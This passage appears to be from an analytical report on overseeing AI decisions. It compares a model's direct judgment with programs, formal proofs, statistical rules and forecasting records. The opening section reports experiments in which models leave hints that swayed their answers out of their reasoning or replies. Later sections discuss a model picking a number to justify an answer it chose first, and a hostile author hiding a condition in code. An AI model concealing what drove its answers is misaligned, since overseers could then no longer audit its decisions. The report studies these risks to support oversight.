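| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
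| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to an expert or to their own past answers. That would be a problem for the grant office, where a note in the file saying that a senior caseworker thinks the family qualifies would work much like the professor's opinion. But the two measures differ by more than 40 percentage points on this kind of hint, and Young didn't check either against human readers. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the hints in the newer experiment were more explicit, that the model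 may have changed, and that the judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgment. Models in these experiments often left out something that changed their answer, but the results don't yet give a reliable rate.

These models write out long reasoning and then a shorter reply for the user, and it also makes a large difference which of these the overseer can read. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87% of the reasoning but only 29% of the replies. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies. An office that stores only the replies would lose most of the evidence.

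*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that looking for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The first point seems partly right. The professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it. If the model then relied on that argument, its written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal process.

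Incomplete reasoning is still a problem for an auditor who needs to know what would have changed the answer. If the model would have refused the family without the senior caseworker's note, the auditor needs to know about the note, however good the argument in the transcript is.

A hint, such as the professor's opinion in these experiments, can also influence a model when it writes a program. The model might choose a different formula or number, and the program would then compute the hinted answer without any sign of the hint. The experiments are often taken as support for programs because the hint can't affect the interpreter, but that only rules out influence while the program runs.

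### What a short program can hide

Suppose the office uses the rent version of the grant, with its 20% threshold, and asks a model about the family with the aunt. The model writes this one-off program:

```python
base_risk = 0.18   # families with similar income and savings
loan_risk = 0.03   # extra risk from owing money to a relative
risk = base_risk + loan_risk
print("pay" if risk > 0.20 else "do not pay")
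```

The interpreter adds the two numbers, gets 0.21 and prints "pay". The program is a faithful explanation of that output, and an official can read all of it in ten seconds. But it contains almost none of the reasoning that matters. It would print "do not pay" if `loan_risk` were 0.02 or less, and nothing in it shows why the value is 0.03.

The model could have arrived at the same four lines in several ways. It may have drawn its number from a study of informal debt, or guessed it. Or the file may have contained a sympathetic note from a caseworker, and the model may have chosen "pay" first and then picked a number large enough to produce that answer. Lyu and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim the translation stage is interpretable, and nearly all the judgment here happened in that stage. The pear program has the same gap, since its two densities came from the model's memory,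 but anyone can look those up.

Even so, the program gives the official definite numbers to question, which a paragraph of reasoning might not. The official can ask where the 0.18 came from and compare it with the office's own records. If nobody can find a source for the 0.03, the official knows that the decision to pay rests on an unsupported guess. A model that wrote only "the loan makes this family somewhat more vulnerable" would have made the same guess, but it would be harder to dispute.

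The office could also repeat the hint experiment on the program. It could ask the model for the program twenty times with the caseworker's note in the file and twenty times without it, then check whether `loan_risk` tends to be higher with the note. That would be a lot of work for one family, but a reasonable way to test a model before relying on it.

A standing program mostly removes the worry that the model chose its answer first. If the model wrote the program in January and the family applied in March, the model can't have picked 0.03 to get this family paid. It could still have chosen numbers that favor some kinds of family over others, but the office can check for that by running the program on past applications. The inputs remain a weak point, since the model can still leave the aunt's $2,000 out of `income` so that the original grant is approved.

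Sometimes the program hands the hard part straight back to a model:

```python
if ask_model("Is the aunt's $2,000 a genuine loan?", file) == "no":
    income = income + 2000
```

The interpreter then guarantees only that the family's income went up if the model answered "no". That answer is still direct judgment, though on a narrower question. If the program records each call, the office at least knows which question the model answered and what its answer was.

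### Whether people notice the mistakes they can see

All of this assumes that people who can see how a system works will use what they see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, the same kind of formula that beat the experts in Meehl's studies.

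In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part online. Most saw a model that used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and were shown either its formula with the weights or only its prediction. Another group had no model. Every version of the model gave the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference in behavior between the people who saw different versions had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

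For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. An attentive participant could correct for this.

People who saw the simple formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, which is what the adviser in the grant example wants to do. But they didn't follow the model any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on the two odd apartments. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

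The other two experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Without the note, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't, but with it, the difference practically disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible formula probably gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

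An office that wanted caseworkers to catch a program's mistakes could ask them for their own answer before showing them the program's, and it could flag families who are unlike those the program usually handles. Neither step simplifies the formula. Simply giving every caseworker the code might do more harm than good.

These results may not carry over to people reading programs. The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, not trained auditors, and the formula had no faulty line for them to find. It was reasonable but failed on unusual apartments. A programmer looking for a `<=` that should be a `<` has a different task and knows that the program may contain an error. But a caseworker who sees one family after another, each with a program's answer attached, is in a position much like that of the participants pricing apartments.

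### Tests and counterfactual queries

Overseers can learn a lot about a program without reading it. The simplest way is to run it on cases where they already know the right answer. For the grant, the best cases are at the boundaries. A family with two children and an income of $39,999 should qualify, but the same family with an income of $40,000 should not. The second case would reveal that a program uses `<=` instead of `<` for the income test, an error a tired reader might miss.

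An overseer can also make counterfactual queries, checking what the answer would have been if some fact had been different. The office and the adviser can both do this without knowing any Python. The office can rerun the program without the aunt's $2,000 and compare the results to find out whether that money made the family lose its grant. The adviser can tell a parent how much extra work they can accept by repeatedly narrowing the range of incomes where the answer changes. If the limit lies between $30,000 and $50,000, about 15 runs will find it to the dollar.

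People can put the same questions to a model that judges directly, but the results are harder to interpret. If they ask the model whether it would have decided differently without the loan, its answer may not be true. It's better to remove the loan from the file and have the model judge the case again. But the answer might change because the loan mattered, because the file now reads differently, or because the model's answer would have changed on a second attempt anyway. The office could separate these explanations by repeating the test enough times. One run is enough for a program that doesn't call a model.

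Tests cover only the cases someone runs. Suppose a program for the grant accepts incomes up to $60,000, savings up to $20,000 and as many as ten children, all in whole numbers, which allows about 13 billion possible families. If a hostile author adds a line that refuses only families with two children, an income of $31,417 and savings of $11,873, a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of hitting that combination. Anyone reading a five-line program would spot the line at once, but they might miss it in a program of 50,000 lines, particularly if the author had spread the condition across several places.

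### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input at once, an approach called formal verification. The overseer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, spelling out every step in a formal language. A program called a proof checker checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

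For the grant, a useful specification would be that if a family qualifies, an otherwise identical family with less income also qualifies. Nobody could prove this for the program with the hidden line, because it approves a family with an income of $35,000, two children and savings of $11,873 but rejects the same family if its income is $31,417. The overseer would learn that something was wrong without running tests or reading the code.

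Kleppmann (a computer scientist) made the case for combining this method with AI in December 2025, and the argument is simple.

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so overseers can trust it without trusting the model. On this view, it is better for an AI system to prove its code correct than for people to review the code, or even write it.

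AI systems can now write proofs far too long for anyone to read. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Because a computer has checked the steps of the new proof, mathematicians only have to confirm that the final theorem and the definitions it uses correctly express Fermat's claim.

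The next month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied the same approach to ordinary software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). Verification had previously taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), all the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source code, feeding programs huge numbers of random or distorted inputs to find crashes.

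According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted each of those existing fuzz tests into a formal specification, and Claude then had to prove that the program met it. The tests had tried many inputs without a crash, but the proof had to show that no input under 64 megabytes could cause one. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is the instructions the processor runs, so they would also catch errors introduced by the compiler. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

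While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-parsing library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them. For people who rely on this software, finding these bugs may be as valuable as the proofs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, from each of the 239 places where the fuzz tests fed data into the libraries. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't apply if a program reaches the libraries by another route or if a real processor behaves differently from the model.

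The no-crash proofs also don't show that the libraries give correct answers. The grant program could easily be proved not to crash, and so could a version with `<=` in the wrong place or one that refused everybody. To rule out wrong answers, someone has to specify what the program should output. OpenNET reports that the project did this in at least one case, by proving that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard.

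Drawing on their experience at a company that verifies software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model formalize some of Anthropic's own software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured merely to hear that a system is formally verified, because people use the phrase for many different things and verified systems can still have bugs.

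This matters a lot if the same AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof. The checker will stop the system from proving something false, but the system can still prove something true and unimportant. For example, a program that refuses every family with savings of exactly $11,873 can also meet the specification about lower incomes. An overseer who doesn't trust the system therefore has to write the specification, or at least read it carefully.

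Proofs save the overseer the most work when the specification is much shorter than the program. For example, "This never crashes" is one sentence but can cover thousands of instructions, and Fermat's theorem is a single line at the end of 13 million lines. A full specification of the grant would be about as long as the program because it would have to state every limit and comparison in the rule. If the written rule uses "under" but both the specification and the program use `<=`, the proof will succeed despite the error. Someone who knows the rule still has to compare it with the specification and test the program on families whose correct answers they already know.

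## The case for direct judgment

Supporters of direct judgment point out that a program can use only the facts its author planned for. The grant program takes three numbers, but a caseworker, or a model that reads the whole file, can also notice that part of a family's "income" is an insurance payment for a burnt kitchen. Nobody can list every such fact in advance, so supporters want a decision-maker that can take unexpected facts into account.

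OpenAI gave a similar reason when it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version follows five broad values and drops much of the detailed style guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This is a reason to let a model use some judgment, but it doesn't show how good that judgment will be. OpenAI also kept firm boundaries and human oversight.

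The objection that experts deal with one person, not a group, is an older version of this view. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a delinquent will either reoffend or not, whatever the rate among others like him, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued the opposite, that if every patient were unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients either. Recht quotes both and places Meehl between them, but closer to Hill.

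### Why a statistical rule wins on average

Recht accepts that formulas have usually matched or beaten experts, but he thinks the comparison was biased in their favor. Researchers scored both sides by their average over many cases, and a statistical rule would win on that measure almost by definition.

Suppose a parole board forecasts the probability $p$ that each prisoner will reoffend, and let $y$ be 1 if the prisoner does and 0 if not. The Brier score for one forecast is $(p-y)^2$, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. The board's overall score is the average over all $N$ prisoners.

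Recht sorts the prisoners into groups with identical records. Everyone in a group must get the same forecast, because the forecast may depend only on the record. If the group with record $x$ contains $n_x$ prisoners, gets the forecast $p_x$, and turns out to have a share $q_x$ who reoffend, the average score is

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\left[q_x(1-p_x)^2 + (1-q_x)\,p_x^2\right]$$

Each group has its own bracket, so the board can do its best for each group separately. Multiplying out the bracket and rearranging gives

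$$q_x(1-p_x)^2 + (1-q_x)\,p_x^2 = (p_x-q_x)^2 + q_x(1-q_x)$$

The board can't change the last term, which depends only on how the prisoners behave. The squared term is zero when $p_x = q_x$, so the best possible forecast is the share of the group that reoffends, which is the kind of number an actuary looks up in a table.

In an invented example, 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. Forecasting 0.3 for everyone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A psychiatrist who has a feeling about each prisoner but no real insight in effect assigns 0.1 to a random half and 0.5 to the rest. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the true rate, which adds 0.2² = 0.04, so the psychiatrist scores 0.25. Goldberg's clinicians suffered the same kind of loss by applying their own weights inconsistently.

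A different score can change the best forecast, but the best forecast still depends only on the group's rate. If the board counts correct yes-or-no predictions, it should predict that none of the 100 will reoffend, and it will be right 70 times. Picking 30 prisoners at random as the likely reoffenders would be right about 58 times. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing the metric determines the best procedure.

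This argument, though, depends on the assumption that the psychiatrist knows nothing relevant beyond the record. Suppose instead that 25 of the 50 prisoners who got 0.5 reoffend, and only five of the 50 who got 0.1. The psychiatrist then scores 0.17 and beats the table. They would tie if 20 reoffended in the first group and 10 in the second. So an expert can win on average, but only by finding real differences between people whose records look the same, and only if those differences are large enough to outweigh the expert's mistakes. The comparisons since 1928 suggest that experts seldom do this.

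The table also needs to be right. Nobody knows $q_x$ until the outcomes are known, so the board has to estimate it from earlier prisoners. If there are few earlier cases, or the records leave out important facts, even the actuary's best table may be poor.

### Conditions and costs

Recht identifies three conditions that Meehl's problems have to meet. The list of possible outcomes must be short, the facts must be machine-readable so that the cases can be sorted into groups, and the future must resemble the past.

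Language models can read far more than earlier computers could. Meehl remarked in 1986 that computers could still barely recognize printed characters, whereas Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records. The case for direct judgment by an AI system is therefore somewhat different from the case for a human expert, because a language model is a trained statistical system that can also take in facts nobody turned into a numbered item. For example, it can read a long letter from an employer, which had no place in Burgess's 21-item parole score.

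Stability is a harder problem. If the share of prisoners who reoffend rises from 30% to 50%, a board that still forecasts 0.3 scores 0.29, while one that noticed the change could get a better score of 0.25. According to Recht, statistical rules lose accuracy quickly in practice. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. In Meehl's framework, anyone who sees signs of a change can give that information to the statistician too, but this only helps if somebody updates the rule.

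Rules also affect the people who use them. Recht worries that practitioners who defer to software all day lose their expertise, tire of entering everything into computer systems, and become complacent. This could leave an office with nobody able to notice that its rule is out of date.

People may also lose discretion without anyone formally taking it away. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Presumably a judge who releases someone against advice expects more blame if the release goes wrong.

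Recht thinks the loss of discretion matters, because a doctor or trial judge often considers benefits that no score measures, and the person affected cares about their own case, not the average. But discretion can also be used badly. Burgess developed the parole score partly because he wanted a more liberal parole system, and he thought a formula would be fairer and less political than the officials who consulted it.

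### The broken leg

Meehl's own best-known example favors the expert. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance that he goes near zero. The table will still give 90% because it has no column for broken legs.

Adding a column to the table would fix this one case, but the next exception could be a funeral or a snowstorm. Meehl accepted that people are good at noticing such things and that the statistical methods of the time were not. He did not think this gave clinicians a general license to overrule the table, and wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word." A clinician who says "this one is different" is making a prediction, and someone can count how often such predictions come true. If they are less accurate than the table's, the clinic should ignore them.

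The Brier score, where lower is better, shows why the counting matters. On the Friday with the broken leg, the table's forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81, and a clinician who forecasts 0 scores 0, which is a large gain. But suppose the same clinician lowers the forecast to 0.5 whenever Glotz looks tired, and tiredness doesn't affect his habits. Each of those Fridays worsens the clinician's score relative to the table's by an average of 0.4² = 0.16, so five of them cancel almost the entire gain from spotting the broken leg, even though the broken leg is what the clinician will remember.

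Meehl's test, however, needs an outcome to check decisions against. For the rent version of the grant, the office can wait a year and see whether the families its caseworkers treated as exceptions fell behind. But nothing that happens later will show whether the caseworker on the original grant was right to disregard the insurance money for the kitchen. Another person would have to judge whether that decision served the purpose of the rule, perhaps on appeal.

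### Overrides in hiring and bail

When outcomes are known, researchers can score the overrides, as Meehl asked. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

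Half of the workers in these jobs left within about 99 days, so the researchers mainly measured how long people stayed. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed about 25% longer. Managers still had discretion at this point, so the gain came from adding a rule to human judgment rather than replacing it.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired better workers. The managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work, since exceptions had no link to higher output in the firms that recorded output per hour.

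These results come from comparing managers, not from an experiment. The researchers could not see who was offered a job, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants hired after every green applicant had turned the job down. They tried to allow for this and for differences between groups of applicants. Their results show that the bad exceptions outweighed the good ones, not that every exception was a mistake.

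Bail decisions allow a more direct test. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The judge sees the risk scores and a recommendation before deciding. By law, the decision should depend only on whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends.

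A judge might override the algorithm just because they want to release more people than it recommends. To separate this preference from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

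The researchers couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. The same problem weakened the Pennsylvania parole comparison. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved.

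Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

That last group is good evidence that expert judgment can add something. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions, using only the facts that the first one had. The less skilled judges did worse than the algorithm's imitation of them, as Goldberg's clinicians had done against models of themselves. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so they must have been making good use of information that neither algorithm had. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more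 weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A court would have had difficulty identifying the skilled judges in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and similar politics. The only noticeable difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The practical lesson, which is close to Meehl's, is that an institution that wants to benefit from good overrides has to track how each person's overrides turn out, and then perhaps let some people override more freely than others.

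Angelova and colleagues also summarize medical research, where the findings are more mixed. A 2021 study found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they are better informed. Radiologists who saw an algorithm's predictions did not make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

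### When to trust intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when expert intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgments, while Klein had studied people who make good ones under pressure. They expected to disagree about most things, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed.

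Klein and colleagues expected fire commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognized the kind of fire, imagined how their first idea would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. In another example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the reverse of the signs in adults.

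Kahneman's formative example was his own failure as a young man in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling did not go away. He called it the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein explain the difference between these cases by two conditions:

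- The environment must be regular enough to learn from, with stable links between the signs an expert can see and what happens next.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn those links, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Direct judgment can be skilled even in an uncertain environment. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good play still reliably improves a player's chances. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their skill, because people who lack skill usually don't know it.

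The fire commanders and nurses plausibly meet both conditions, because they see the result within minutes or days, and burning buildings and sick babies behave in fairly regular ways. Parole psychiatrists met neither condition very well. A bail judge sees many cases but may not learn how most of them turned out.

Under these conditions, formulas can also do well, provided that someone writes down the environment's stable signs. After the researchers had identified the signs the nurses used, they were able to teach them to new nurses, and a hospital could presumably put them in a checklist as well. In a really irregular environment, neither formulas nor intuition has much information to use. Problems therefore can't be divided simply by giving formulas the regular ones and intuition the rest. Intuition has its clearest advantage before anyone has identified and recorded the signs, or where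 doing so wouldn't be worth the effort.

An AI system's equivalent of an expert's track record is a large set of scored judgments, which forecasting provides.

### Forecasts written as functions

In May 2024, Ozzie Gooen of QURI, a group that develops forecasting tools, proposed that forecasters should submit programs instead of numbers. On most platforms, someone answering "Will this happen in 2024?" types in a probability and comes back to revise it. If they start at 90% in January, they may want to lower the figure steadily to 10% by December as long as nothing has happened. They could instead submit the whole plan at once:

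```python
def forecast(day):   # day 0 is January 1, day 365 is December 31
    return 0.90 - 0.80 * day / 365
```

The platform can run this on any date. On April 10, day 100, it returns 0.68. Readers can see in January the probability the forecaster expects to give in October, and they can object to the straight line if they think the chance should fall faster.

Gooen called these programs scorable functions, because the platform can run them and score the results by a measure such as the Brier score. They become more useful when they take more inputs. A tournament might call for a function that predicts US inflation for any month over three years, given the interest rate and the unemployment rate. Each function would contain many conditional forecasts. Unlike most statistical models, such a function could be based on its author's judgment as much as on past data. In this report's terms,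 it would be a standing program, and possibly a mechanical rule not based on an actuarial table.

A reader of the proposal raised an objection that applies to formalization generally. The reader imagined a forecaster who expects life expectancy to follow its recent trend until a cure for cancer arrives around 2030, adding three years in rich countries and, two years later, a year and a half in poorer ones. The reader thought a sentence described this view better than any function could. Gooen replied that nobody could score the sentence until it specified the size and uncertainty of the jumps, and that a language model could translate it into a function. Both have a point, because the function is more precise than the forecaster's actual opinion, but the forecast can't be scored without that precision.

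Gooen later became much less enthusiastic about scorable functions because language models had improved. He expected people to ask a model for a forecast when they needed one, and the model to do most of the work at that point. Functions no longer seemed to him the best way to store knowledge about the world. He thought it would be better to treat the language model itself as the scorable function and rate how well it forecasts overall. He still saw some use for functions as one kind of output a model might produce.

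This repeats Meehl's test with a language model in place of the clinician. A good overall record gives people a reason to rely on a model's next forecast even if they can't follow its reasoning. Someone who disagrees with a particular forecast can compare their own record with the model's or ask it for its reasons, but they can't find and change the assumption that produced the number.

### AI forecasters in 2026

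The forecasting platform Metaculus has scored forecasters this way since 2024. In each tournament, a team of the best AI forecasting bots answers the same questions as a team of ten professional human forecasters. A raw hit rate would mean little, since anyone can predict that the sun will rise, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) argues that forecasters can only be ranked against each other. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

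| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap nearly vanished within a year, and neither of the 2026 results is statistically distinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

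Other contests had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandons his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind after AI systems took five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, though he has worked with a company that makes one of those systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

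Questions about elections or car sales rarely come with a tidy table of past cases, and the relevant facts are scattered through the news. Systems built on language models now answer such questions about as well as the best human forecasters, which gives considerable support to direct judgment. But the results rank whole systems, most of which contain ordinary code as well as a model, so they don't show how much direct judgment contributes.

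The winner of the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2, is an example. According to its maker, as reported by Metaculus, it is a Python program that runs several searches at once, asks language models for forecasts, builds probability distributions for numerical questions, checks that the answers follow the platform's rules, and combines the results of several runs. The code organizes the judgments that the models make about what will happen. Metaculus declines to say which part of the design explains the bot's success. A model could also write a short program to extend a trend before settling on a number, and the leaderboard would not show this.

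Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which come much closer to pure direct judgment. Each gives a model the question and a summary of the news, then prompts it to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before stating a probability. Bots of this kind came first among all bots in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the next. By spring 2026, none reached the top ten. More elaborate systems had overtaken them, but those systems differed in their research and models as well as their code.

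Metaculus used a survey of the bots' makers to compare 33 features of the bots with their scores in the spring tournament. Bots that explicitly estimated base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before, did no better than the others (correlation 0.02). Bots whose code pushed forecasts closer to 0% or 100% tended to do worse (−0.30), and bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to do better (0.34). None of these results was statistically significant after Metaculus allowed for the number of features it had tested. With about 40 bots, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit from estimating base rates, and a model may use base rates without being told to.

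In the spring, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, where code might seem most likely to help, and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But the comparison included only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against giving the difference much weight.

Very simple rules remain hard to beat on some questions. On the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, forecasters see the current market price, yet 442 of 527 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A one-line program that repeated the price would have outperformed most of them, although the price combines other people's judgments.

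Gooen's functions were mainly meant for conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists first among the things researchers have yet to test properly. An example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A function for inflation gives an answer for every combination of interest rate and unemployment, and all the answers follow from the same assumptions. Someone could ask a language model about a thousand combinations one at a time, but they would then have to check whether its answers are consistent.

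## Splitting a task between a model and a program

GreeneiBot2, which combines model forecasts with ordinary code, fits the third view. People who hold this view ask which parts of a question should be handled by a program and which by direct judgment. A model can supply the inputs to a fixed formula, a program can pass a model small pieces of a large task, or a rule can determine when to get another opinion.

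### Collecting facts and combining them

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer complained that the debate about experts and formulas had looked too much at how people combine facts and too little at how they collect them. Either step can be mechanical, meaning that it follows rules set in advance, as a written test does, or clinical, meaning that it depends on someone's judgment, as an interviewer's impressions do. An expert who interviews job applicants and predicts how well they will do the job uses judgment for both steps. If the interviewer instead rates the applicants on a few traits and a formula turns the ratings into predictions, only the first step depends on judgment.

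Sawyer sorted the results of 45 studies in this way. Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, reproduces a tally of how often each approach predicted significantly better or worse than the alternatives it was compared with.

| How people collected the facts | How they combined them | Comparisons | Better | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
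| Judgment | Judgment | 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Judgment | Formula | 12 | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| Fixed rules | Judgment | 12 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Fixed rules | Formula | 32 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | Judgment | 24 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | Formula | 10 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Formulas that used both kinds of facts did best, which suggests that judgments contain useful information that tests and records miss. People who combined both kinds in their heads never did better than the alternatives. But ten comparisons is not many, and each approach was compared with different alternatives, so the percentages give only a rough ranking.

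Later studies of managers differ on how much a formula adds. At IBM, assessors watched candidates do exercises and had their test results. A formula that combined this information had a correlation of 0.62 with how much the managers' responsibilities later grew, compared with 0.37 for the assessors' overall judgment. The researchers didn't try the formula on new people, so 0.62 is probably too high. In a study of nearly 6,000 people at the Bell telephone companies, the correlation was 0.46 for a formula and 0.44 for the assessors.

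### Rating an interview transcript

A language model could take the interviewer's place. In an invented example, the grant office wants to hire a caseworker and gives a model the transcript of each interview. The model rates five cues from 1 to 5 and quotes the words that best support each rating, but it doesn't recommend anyone. The office's published formula then adds up the ratings, counting the first one double. Applicants with at least 20 points out of 30 get a second interview.

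| Cue | Weight | Rating | Words the model quoted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts before acting | 2 | 4 | "The payslip looked wrong, so I rang the employer." | 8 |
| Explains rules clearly | 1 | 3 | "You add up what comes in, minus some things." | 3 |
| Stays calm with upset clients | 1 | 4 | "I let him finish, then asked what he needed by Friday." | 4 |
| Admits mistakes | 1 | 2 | "If anything went wrong, it was usually the computer." | 2 |
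| Has relevant experience | 1 | 3 | "Two years on the front desk of a housing charity." | 3 |

This applicant scores exactly 20 and gets the second interview. One point less on any cue would have meant a rejection.

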